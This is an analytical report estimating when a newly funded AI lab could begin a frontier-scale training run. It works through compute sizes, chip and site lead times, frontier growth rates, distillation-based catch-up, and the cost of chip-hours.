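# Estimating when a new, well-funded AI lab could run a frontier training run

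## The question and the quantities it depends on

A training run is the computation that turns an untrained AI model into a working one. Specialized chips pass text, images or other data through the model and, after each batch, adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that its next predictions are slightly better. The largest AI companies do this for months on tens of thousands of chips or more. A *frontier training run* is one about as large as the largest under way at the time. A new company cannot start such a run immediately, even with billions of dollars. It first has to obtain chips, electrical power and a working cluster, and pay for many experiments. The date on which it could start depends mainly on how long it takes to get chips and sites, how much it spends on computing each year, and what one large run costs.

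Investors want to know when a new lab could run a frontier training run. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 "neolabs", research companies that together raised $23 billion over two years. Fewer than 35 per cent of them had released anything commercial. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six such labs will each have their first frontier model, with median dates from April 2031 to June 2039. Governments are interested because the amount of computation in a training run can serve as a legal threshold for regulation. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on computing for AI, projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030. One company may train many of these models, so to know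 how many organizations it will oversee, a regulator also needs to know how quickly a well-funded newcomer could train one.

### The size of a run and the chips it takes

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. An *accelerator* is a chip built for AI computation, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Nvidia's H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers.

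The forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, both from 2024 runs, used about 100,000 H100s each and possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If each chip achieves 30 per cent of its peak speed, one H100 would need about 10¹² seconds for such a run, so 100,000 would need about 10⁷ seconds, or just under four months. These estimates come from outside the labs, and the runs are no longer the largest, but they give the order of magnitude.

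The 30 per cent in this sum is the *utilization* (often abbreviated MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data, memory and one another. *EngGPT2* (2026) gives enough detail about a run some 5,000 times smaller to check how the quantities fit together. The run's main training phase took about 23 days and roughly 235,000 chip-hours on at most 512 Nvidia A100s, an older chip. Average utilization was 21 per cent, or 65.5 × 10¹² FLOP per second per chip. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds and by that speed gives 5.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the paper's figure. At twice the utilization, the same training would have needed half as many chip-hours.

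A lab could in principle use fewer chips by training for longer. Epoch AI argues that this stops being worthwhile at about nine months, because of a trade-off described in its *The Longest Training Run*: a run that starts later has less time but can use better hardware and training methods. Suppose a run must end on a fixed date, lasts *L* years, and uses the hardware and methods available when it starts. If hardware and methods together improve at an exponential rate *g* per year, what the run achieves is proportional to *L*·e^(−*gL*), which is greatest at *L* = 1/*g*. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold each year and hardware for the same price improves 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold combined. That makes *g* about 1.40 and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months (Epoch AI's interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2). On the same assumptions, a two-year run with the same spending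 on hardware would achieve less than half as much. The model assumes that a lab that waits can buy the better chips, which is doubtful if it is at the back of the queue. Still, the conclusion for a new lab is fairly robust: it needs many chips at once, because training for longer is a poor substitute.

The chips also have to work as one machine. Each chip computes part of the same update and must exchange results with the others before the next step can begin, so the lab needs a fast network between them and, usually, a single site with enough power for all of them. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000 H100s in one of its production clusters, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The same number of H100s split among a dozen cloud providers would have the same total peak speed but would be of little use for that run.

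Different chips can be compared by converting them into *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so about 43,000 of them equal 100,000 H100s. This ratio is based on chip specifications, and Epoch AI warns that real performance can differ from them. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is fifteen times the cluster in the example above, though a data center this large might not use all its chips for one run.

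The *final training run* is the one that produces the released model. It excludes the experiments and pilot runs before it, but it can have several stages. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), which examines what developers disclose about their models, asks for the compute of the final run "across all model stages", so it includes training after the first long phase. Most of the figures people quote, including the 3 × 10²⁶ above, cover only the first phase.

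### Why money does not buy the capacity at once

In an essay on why the growth of compute may slow down, Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait for compute. A lab can rent up to about $30 million worth of accelerators almost immediately, and purchases between $30 million and $1 billion take around half a year. At about $3 billion the buyer typically needs a new data center, which takes one to two years, and at $10 billion to $30 billion a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three. Epoch AI calls the one-year figure a best guess and thinks only four months per tenfold increase is also plausible. The essay was written when the largest cluster in existence was 300 megawatts.

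Even a well-funded lab has to wait for chips. Martin reports in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (2026) that Nvidia has indicated supply could fall short of demand by roughly $100 billion next year. The *delivery lead time*, which is the time from ordering accelerators to receiving them, was 26 to 40 weeks for new orders of Nvidia's B300 in November 2026. That figure comes from supply-chain sources quoted in the Taiwanese press, as relayed by eTeknix in *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*.

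A lab can't use a delivered chip until technicians have installed it in a powered building, connected it and tested it. The *project lead time* therefore runs from the decision to obtain computing capacity to the day the lab can use it. Nvidia says that its largest cloud customers brought its new Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time that the previous generation took, as Tom's Hardware reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. A newcomer should plan for longer, because this is a vendor's figure for the world's most experienced buyers, who have their own buildings. Published lead times are comparable only if they cover the same interval. Epoch AI's essay, for instance, uses "lead time" for the whole period from planning a model to deploying it, and describes the term as hard to define.

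### A hypothetical lab

The lab in this report receives its funding on 1 January 2027 and can spend $5 billion a year on compute, or $20 billion in a richer variant. It starts with staff but no accelerators, supplier orders or site. It also has no customers, so its whole compute budget goes into *R&D compute*, which is all computation used to develop models, including experiments, synthetic data and final training runs, but not computation used to serve users.

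This is a large budget for a new lab. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in June 2024, has raised about $8 billion, which the hypothetical lab would spend in nineteen months. Reflection AI, which FutureSearch also follows, rents capacity on the Colossus 2 campus for $150 million a month, or $1.8 billion a year. The budget looks smaller next to those of established companies. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending at around $6 billion in mid-2024 and roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, so the $5 billion lab would start below the mid-2024 level and the $20 billion lab above the mid-2025 level.

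The richer lab is not necessarily faster. If each lab spent its first year's budget on its own data center, $5 billion would pay for one a little larger than those that take one to two years to build in Epoch AI's scheme, while $20 billion would pay for one that takes two to three years. Extra money shortens the wait only if it buys an earlier place in the queue or a site that someone else has already built.

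### The chain of steps

The estimate begins with the size of the run in FLOP. The lab can aim for a fixed size, say 3 × 10²⁶, or for the size of the largest run under way when it starts, which has grown about fivefold a year. The cost of the run depends on its size and on the speed and utilization of the chips. If the lab's budget can't cover both the run and the experiments, it must choose a smaller run or a later date. When the target grows each year, the start date and the size of the run depend on each other, so one can guess a date, work through the steps, and correct the guess until it matches the calculated date.

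Once the lab has committed the money, three kinds of work can happen at the same time: suppliers build and deliver the accelerators, contractors prepare the site and its power supply, and the lab's researchers collect data, write the training code and test their methods on a small scale. The researchers can start before the big cluster is ready because small numbers of chips are available to rent. A thousand rented H100s at 30 per cent utilization perform about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two months, which is half a per cent of the run in the example but enough for many useful experiments.

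Other steps depend on earlier ones. The cluster can't be assembled until the chips have arrived and the building has power, and the final run needs both a working cluster and a settled training method. In practice, these steps can partly overlap. Developers often finish large sites one building at a time, an applicant can seek permits before the funding is complete, and Epoch AI believes that engineers can add new chips to a run in progress. A lab may therefore start the run on part of its cluster, though training would be slower at first.

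The *critical path* is the chain of steps that sets the earliest finishing date, because every other step can be done alongside it. The following example shows how to find it, using round, illustrative durations.

| Step | Earliest start | Months | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix size and price, sign contracts | 1 January 2027 | 1 | 1 February 2027 |
| Delivery of accelerators | 1 February 2027 | 8 | 1 October 2027 |
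| Preparation of a powered site | 1 February 2027 | 12 | 1 February 2028 |
| Research preparation on rented chips | 1 February 2027 | 9 | 1 November 2027 |
| Installation and testing of the cluster | 1 February 2028 | 2 | 1 April 2028 |
| Final training run | 1 April 2028 | 4 | 1 August 2028 |

The stages in the table add up to 36 months, but the project takes 19 because some stages overlap. The critical path consists of the contracts, the site, the cluster and the training run. The accelerators arrive four months before the building is ready for them, so their delivery could slip by three months without delaying the project. Each month lost on the site, however, delays the project by a month.

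If the lab instead rents a nearly finished hall, its site is ready in six months rather than twelve, on 1 August 2027. The chips still arrive on 1 October, so they are now on the critical path. Installation ends on 1 December and the run ends on 1 April 2028. The site is ready six months earlier, but the run ends only four months earlier. Adding the longest lead time in the industry to today's date is therefore a mistake, because which step determines the end date depends on what the lab has done about the others.

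### Three dates

People who ask when a lab will "have" frontier capability may mean when it has enough chips, when it starts its training run or when it finishes the model. In the first version of the example, these dates are 1 October 2027, 1 April 2028 and 1 August 2028, so the first and last are ten months apart.

Press coverage tends to report chips, since companies announce purchases and deliveries. But a lab's ability to start a training run depends on the computing power it can use, whether it owns or rents the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* separates the computing power a developer uses from the power it owns. A lab that rents all its chips can be ahead of one whose own chips are still in a warehouse. The well-known figure of 122 days for xAI's first Colossus cluster covers only the time the company took to build the cluster, and training Grok 3 took additional time.

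The start of the run is the best date to use for when a lab *could* carry out a frontier run, provided that it can also pay for the remaining months. If the frontier is a moving target, the choice between the start and end dates matters even within one run, because at fivefold growth a year the largest runs become about 1.7 times larger in the four months between April and August.

The estimate also needs a definition of when the run ends. *What Carries Forward?* mentions that the time it takes to build a model can mean training alone or training plus the evaluation and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) that follow. In the example, the model is finished when training ends and is released later.

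The quality of the model is a separate question from any of these dates. FutureSearch counts a lab as having a frontier model when it ranks among the top five on a recognized index, or when independent experts judge an unreleased model to be in that class. For Thinking Machines, the lab of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, FutureSearch's median forecasts are 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity by the end of 2028 and a frontier model in January 2032. The intervals around both forecasts are very wide. In the three years between those dates, a lab could complete a very large run and still rank well below the leaders.

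## How large a run the lab must reach

A lab that has yet to buy its chips could choose one of three targets. The first is a fixed amount of compute, and a natural choice is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run with a public estimate. The second moves with the frontier, and the lab can settle for a fraction of the largest run at the time. The third is to match the capability of the leading models as cheaply as possible, without aiming for a particular amount of compute.

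The choice of target can change the estimated date by more than any single lead time. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gets cheaper as chips improve, so a lab that slips by six months loses only those six months. A lab trying to keep up with the largest runs falls further behind with every month of delay. How hard it is to match the leaders' capability depends on how much a newcomer can adopt from them, and there is little evidence on that.

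### The largest runs with a public estimate

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It estimates 3.8 × 10²⁵ for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 4.6 × 10²⁶ for Grok 3, about 1.5 times the forum essay's figure for the same run. Its estimate for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is about 5 × 10²⁶.

Most of these compute figures are outsiders' estimates. If a developer discloses the number of parameters and the amount of training data, or the number of chips and the length of the run, calculating the compute is straightforward. Otherwise, Epoch AI often infers it from the model's scores on standard tests. When its researchers tested this method on models whose compute they knew, their estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the 90 per cent interval for the error extended to a factor of five.

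Epoch AI's list, for example, puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, about a fifth of the forum essay's 3 × 10²⁶. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) assumes that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less to train than Grok 4, which is unlikely if it used an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The higher figure therefore looks more plausible.

Even the Grok 4 figure is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours, but warns that its estimates rely on public statements by xAI that are often vague. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by those hours gives 5.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, or 56 per cent of the 16-bit peak. That utilization is very high, so either xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, which the H100 runs twice as fast, or the true total is closer to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

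There appears to be no public estimate of the size of the training runs behind the closed frontier models of 2026. In September 2026, an Epoch AI overview still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. The overview also gave an outdated figure for the largest data center, so the Grok 4 entry may be outdated too, but no larger run with a published size is known. For some runs, the name and location are public but the size is not. For example, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, told investors in its stock-market prospectus that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, in a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May. The lab's target for 2027 or 2028 is therefore an extrapolation from Grok 4, a model from mid-2025.

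### Why the target moves

Epoch AI estimates that the largest runs grow fivefold a year, with a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. Over the 17 months from July 2025 to December 2026, fivefold yearly growth multiplies the size by 9.8, from 5 × 10²⁶ to about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

If a lab orders enough chips for a run of that size and starts it 18 months later, the largest runs will have grown by a factor of 5^1.5, or 11.2, and the lab's run will be about one eleventh their size. To match them, the lab would have to order about eleven times as much computing power at the outset or train for longer, though it can extend training only so far. In the worked example, where the lab gets its money in January 2027 and starts training 15 months later, the factor is 7.5.

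A lab with a constant budget falls further behind the frontier each year. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 per cent more performance each year, so the lab can enlarge its runs about 1.5-fold annually. Frontier runs grow fivefold over the same period, so the lab's runs shrink relative to them by a factor of 3.4 a year.

Growth may slow because training runs cannot get much longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer runs. If that third is measured in orders of magnitude, removing it reduces fivefold growth to roughly threefold. The following table starts from 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in July 2025 and applies four constant growth rates. In the worked example, the hypothetical lab starts its run in April 2028.

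| Growth per year | Largest run, January 2027 | Largest run, April 2028 | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 5.2-fold |
| 4-fold | 4.0 × 10²⁷ | 2.3 × 10²⁸ | 8-fold |
| 5-fold | 5.6 × 10²⁷ | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 11-fold |
| 6-fold | 7.3 × 10²⁷ | 6.9 × 10²⁸ | 15-fold |

The trend goes by the date on which a developer publishes a model. Runs under way on the same day may already be larger.

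These numbers can be checked against the capacity of a real site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put that data center at 1.1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. At 30 per cent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, all of its chips would need nearly six months for 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and SpaceX shares the site with Anthropic and the software company Cursor. The trend figure for the end of 2026 is possible but close to the limit for one site, unless the developer used 8-bit arithmetic or linked several sites.

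The same check supports the trend less well for 2028. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Under the same assumptions, the whole site could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in four months, which is close to the threefold row of the table. A run of 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP would occupy the site for 14 months. A range of 1 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP therefore seems reasonable for the frontier in April 2028, but the upper end would require lower numerical precision, several sites, or a site larger than any in Epoch AI's projection.

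### A fraction of the frontier, or a place in a growing crowd

Few newcomers need to match the largest run exactly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) treats a model as near the frontier if it used more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. If that compute grows fivefold a year, a model at a tenth of it is 17 months behind. The lab that started 18 months after its order would just miss this threshold, which for April 2028 is between 1 and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

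Fairly few notable models come within a factor of ten of the largest training run. The median since 2010 is three a year, and Epoch AI projects eleven in 2030 in its median scenario.

Passing a fixed compute threshold soon stops showing that a lab is at the frontier. Epoch AI projects over 200 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Its median scenario has 10 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by 2028. The 2030 count would be 61 if investment in the largest cluster stalls at $30 billion and 528 if it reaches $1 trillion. The count of models above 10²⁷ FLOP follows about a year behind and passes 100 by 2030. The first model above 10²⁸ FLOP appears in 2027, 2028 or 2029, depending on the scenario.

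These projections date from May 2025, and outsiders cannot check their accuracy because developers have stopped publishing the size of their runs. They also exclude models that are not notable by Epoch AI's criteria and count several models trained from the same base as one. These limitations do not change the conclusion for the hypothetical lab. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have been the world's largest in early 2025. In April 2028 it would be between a twentieth and an eightieth the size of the largest run if the three- to fivefold annual growth trends hold, and it would be one of several dozen in its class.

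### Why the trend may mislead

The largest runs have not always produced the best models. Epoch AI points out that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its compute. The largest runs grew fivefold a year over the same period. A lab that set its target in 2024 from the growth of the largest runs would have bought far more compute than it needed to compete.

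The best-known case is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times the compute of the one before, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern.

The reason is how developers divide a run's compute between two phases. In *pretraining*, the long first phase, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In *post-training*, developers refine the model, increasingly by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards it for successful attempts at tasks. Until 2024, most developers used about a hundred times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Then they found methods for training "reasoning models", which work through a problem in many steps before answering.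 By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have required more experiments, post-training data and time, and Anthropic was ahead of it in coding. It chose a smaller model, which it released in August 2025.

Labs can't save compute this way indefinitely. One estimate that Epoch AI cites has post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training that starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months. After that, tripling post-training compute would greatly increase the total for the run. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

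OpenAI's later figures are consistent with that forecast, though they do not confirm it. In November 2026 the company's chief scientist published the *log-perplexity* of its base models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, one on each side of a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes this as support for the view that developers are still getting gains from pretraining.

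None of this gives the size of a run in FLOP. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, without separating the two. Better methods could therefore account for most of it. The measurements also come from a small set of held-out code, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi considers this possible but doubts it.

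Developers may also hold back by choice. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August 2026 that the company had temporarily slowed scaling because of the incident involving its agents and the AI company Hugging Face, and early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. Pachocki has since proposed that developers agree on levels of perplexity, among other measurements, that none of them will pass until they can monitor their models better. A short pause barely affects the estimate, since two months at fivefold annual growth is a factor of 1.3. A lasting agreement would matter much more because it would let a newcomer catch up with the frontier, though the newcomer would then be bound by it too.

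Which compute to count is also somewhat uncertain. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, counting only the small model's training run understates the compute used to produce it. This matters for a new lab because it may be able to use a large model that another company has paid for.

### Matching capability with less compute

The capability a lab must reach also rises over time, unless the lab aims for a past level. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, which is Epoch AI's median estimate, matching Grok 4 in April 2028 would take about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train. Published estimates of this rate range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, which puts the compute needed between 5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP. But in 2028 a model as good as Grok 4 will be nearly three years behind the leaders. To count as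 a frontier lab, the new lab has to match the leading models of that year, whose developers also use the better methods and run them on more chips.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can do this. Its focus is on Chinese and open-model companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two of the better-known Chinese developers, combined. The hypothetical lab would be in a similar position, since its $5 billion a year is a tenth of the roughly $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). However, OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. If that share is the same in 2026, the lab would have a fifth of OpenAI's R&D compute, and the $20 billion lab would have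 four fifths. Both shares will be smaller by 2028 if OpenAI's spending continues to rise.

An efficiency gain helps a follower catch up only if the leaders can't use it too. If everyone adopts a method that halves the cost of training, a tenfold gap remains tenfold. The essay applies this test to three ways of catching up.

The essay's author sees no reason to expect poorer labs to innovate faster, and thinks the opposite more likely. Researchers need a lot of compute to find out whether an idea works at scale, and some ideas, including the Transformer architecture behind today's language models, save more as runs get larger. The leaders also pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The Transformer-based language model, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google and OpenAI.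 Still, scarcity can make researchers inventive, and a company whose runs are small loses little money if a risky method fails. DeepSeek, for example, developed a more economical attention mechanism and a well-known reinforcement learning method.

**Copying known methods.** Followers can skip much of the work of discovery because they know that something is possible and often roughly how to do it. Within seven months of the release of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team had built a system that came fairly close, scoring about 80 on the usual measure compared with AlphaFold 2's 90. Several labs produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

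Copying takes time, however. Even a lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leaders would keep improving their models during that time. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of finding out what works. The leaders can also copy from these two labs, especially when the two labs publish their models.

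This last objection is weaker for a new lab, which can keep its methods secret and has little that the leaders would want to copy. If it hires its first researchers from the leading companies, as new labs often do, it also starts with much of what those companies know. This advantage fades as the leaders' methods change.

**Training on a stronger model's outputs.** In what developers loosely call *distillation*, a lab trains its own model on many answers produced by a stronger one. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from R1. The table below gives the models' scores on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME and MATH, and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

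| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The distilled 7-billion-parameter model scores less than five points below R1 on MATH but over 22 points below it on GPQA. Distillation cuts the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA and by a factor of more than a hundred on MATH. A lab that measured its progress by MATH alone would therefore badly overestimate how close it was to a frontier run.

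Broader comparisons suggest smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the method, so the author treats sixfold as an upper bound on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's small models, which the author takes to be distilled from larger ones, provide similar evidence. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 per cent of the time, though the small models do worse on tasks that require a lot of knowledge.

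The amount of data involved is modest. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and the essay estimates from the alleged number of exchanges that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens.

Distilling the leading labs' models has limits. Those labs can keep their best models to themselves or offer them only to selected customers. Distilled models tend to do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and less well elsewhere. A lab that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task still has to build reinforcement learning environments and pay for the training.

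According to the essay, distillation probably narrows a tenfold gap severalfold without closing it, and the other two routes add little. After a fourfold gain, the lab that arrives with one eleventh of the frontier's compute would still need 2.8 times as much to match the frontier. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, that puts the lab about eight months behind.

### How far to trust that conclusion

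The author calls the evidence "pretty limited" and says another breakthrough like reasoning models could overturn the conclusion. The actual record of labs that follow the frontier is somewhat encouraging. In October 2026, the best *open-weight* model (one whose parameters anyone can download) matched the cyber capabilities of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That lag is close to the eight months above, but one model in one field is weak evidence, and nobody has published how much compute the model took. More generally, Epoch AI expects frontier capabilities to become widely available in less than a year.

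Microsoft has come even closer. It reported that the base model of its MAI-2 has a log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), so the figures are comparable. But this is weak evidence of what a poorer lab could do, because Microsoft is one of the world's largest buyers of computing power and perplexity covers only pretraining.

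A new lab can also download an open-weight model and spend its compute on post-training, which is probably the quickest way to a competitive product. But the lab would then depend on others to keep publishing their best work, and Alibaba already keeps its strongest models closed. This approach also wouldn't show whether the lab can carry out a large pretraining run, which is the question here.

Other evidence points to a widening gap. The leaders use their own best models to speed up their research, which a follower without those models can't do to the same extent. This effect was modest when the essay appeared in April, and its author expected it to grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that in November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, a record and above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Zhipu AI's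 chief executive, Tang Jie, has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

The severalfold gain seems a fair allowance for a lab with experienced staff, and planning on more would be unwise. The hypothetical lab could then consider two run sizes for April 2028. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would match the largest run with a public estimate. A run of 1 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use about a tenth of the compute of the likely frontier, and if the lab also distilled and copied well, its model might be within a year of the best.

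## Turning a training run into chips, weeks and dollars

The two candidate sizes for the hypothetical lab's April 2028 run are 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and 1 to 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. To compare either with a budget or a chip order, the lab needs to know how many chip-hours the run would take and what each chip-hour costs. Two short formulas give a first estimate.

### From a model to FLOP

The main phase of training a language model takes roughly

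training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

A chip performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP, to process one token. It then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter. Training therefore takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

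Only active parameters count because many recent models send each token through only a small part of the network. The model behind DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a little below Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for R1. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

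A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with a trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens. The formula doesn't cover reinforcement learning, in which the model also generates many attempts at each task, so a developer must estimate that compute separately.

### From FLOP to chip-hours

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert FLOP into dollars with a formula that splits into two steps:

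chip-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35 per cent utilization, it performs about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in the 3,600 seconds of an hour, so a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 400 million chip-hours. At $2.50 per chip-hour, that costs $1 billion. A run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes ten times as many chip-hours and costs $10 billion.

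The length of the run is the number of chip-hours divided by the number of chips. The smaller run would take 100 days, or 14 weeks, on about 167,000 H100s, 24 weeks on 100,000, and well over two years on 20,000. The last is far longer than the nine months or so after which extending a run stops being worthwhile.

Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4, a run of about the same size, offer a check on this baseline. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost $490 million, half what the formula gives. Most of the difference comes from its estimate of 246 million chip-hours, which implies very high utilization, compared with 400 million in the baseline. The rest comes from its assumed price of $1.90 to $2.20 per chip-hour. The two calculations agree fairly well if the low number of chip-hours is due to 8-bit arithmetic or a smaller run, either of which is likelier than such high utilization.

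Before a lab has run anything, utilization is the least certain number in the formula. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections. At 15 per cent, the baseline run would take 940 million chip-hours and cost $2.3 billion.

Reinforcement learning uses the chips much less efficiently, because generating text keeps their arithmetic units less busy than training does. Denain and Wu assume 5 to 20 per cent utilization for it in their main text and 1 to 10 per cent in their appendix. If a fifth of the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP goes to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent utilization, that fifth alone takes 280 million chip-hours. The whole run then takes 600 million, and its cost rises from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. A lab that plans a lot of reinforcement learning should therefore estimate its cost separately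 from that of the rest of the run.

Sometimes outsiders know more about the cluster than about the FLOP, and they can then start from the chip-hours. Epoch AI did this for GPT-4.5, using these ranges, which run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| H100s in the cluster | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 165 days |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3 |

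Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million and the three high values $1.2 billion, but the three are unlikely to be all low or all high. If they vary independently and each follows a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median cost is about $390 million, and the 10th and 90th percentiles are about $200 million and $750 million. Even for a past run on a cluster that outsiders have studied in satellite images, the cost is uncertain by a factor of almost two in either direction.

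### What an hour costs in late 2026

The baseline price of $2.50 would have been high for an H100 in 2025 and is slightly low now. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI services and to memory prices, which made new servers so expensive that some operators postponed or abandoned purchases.

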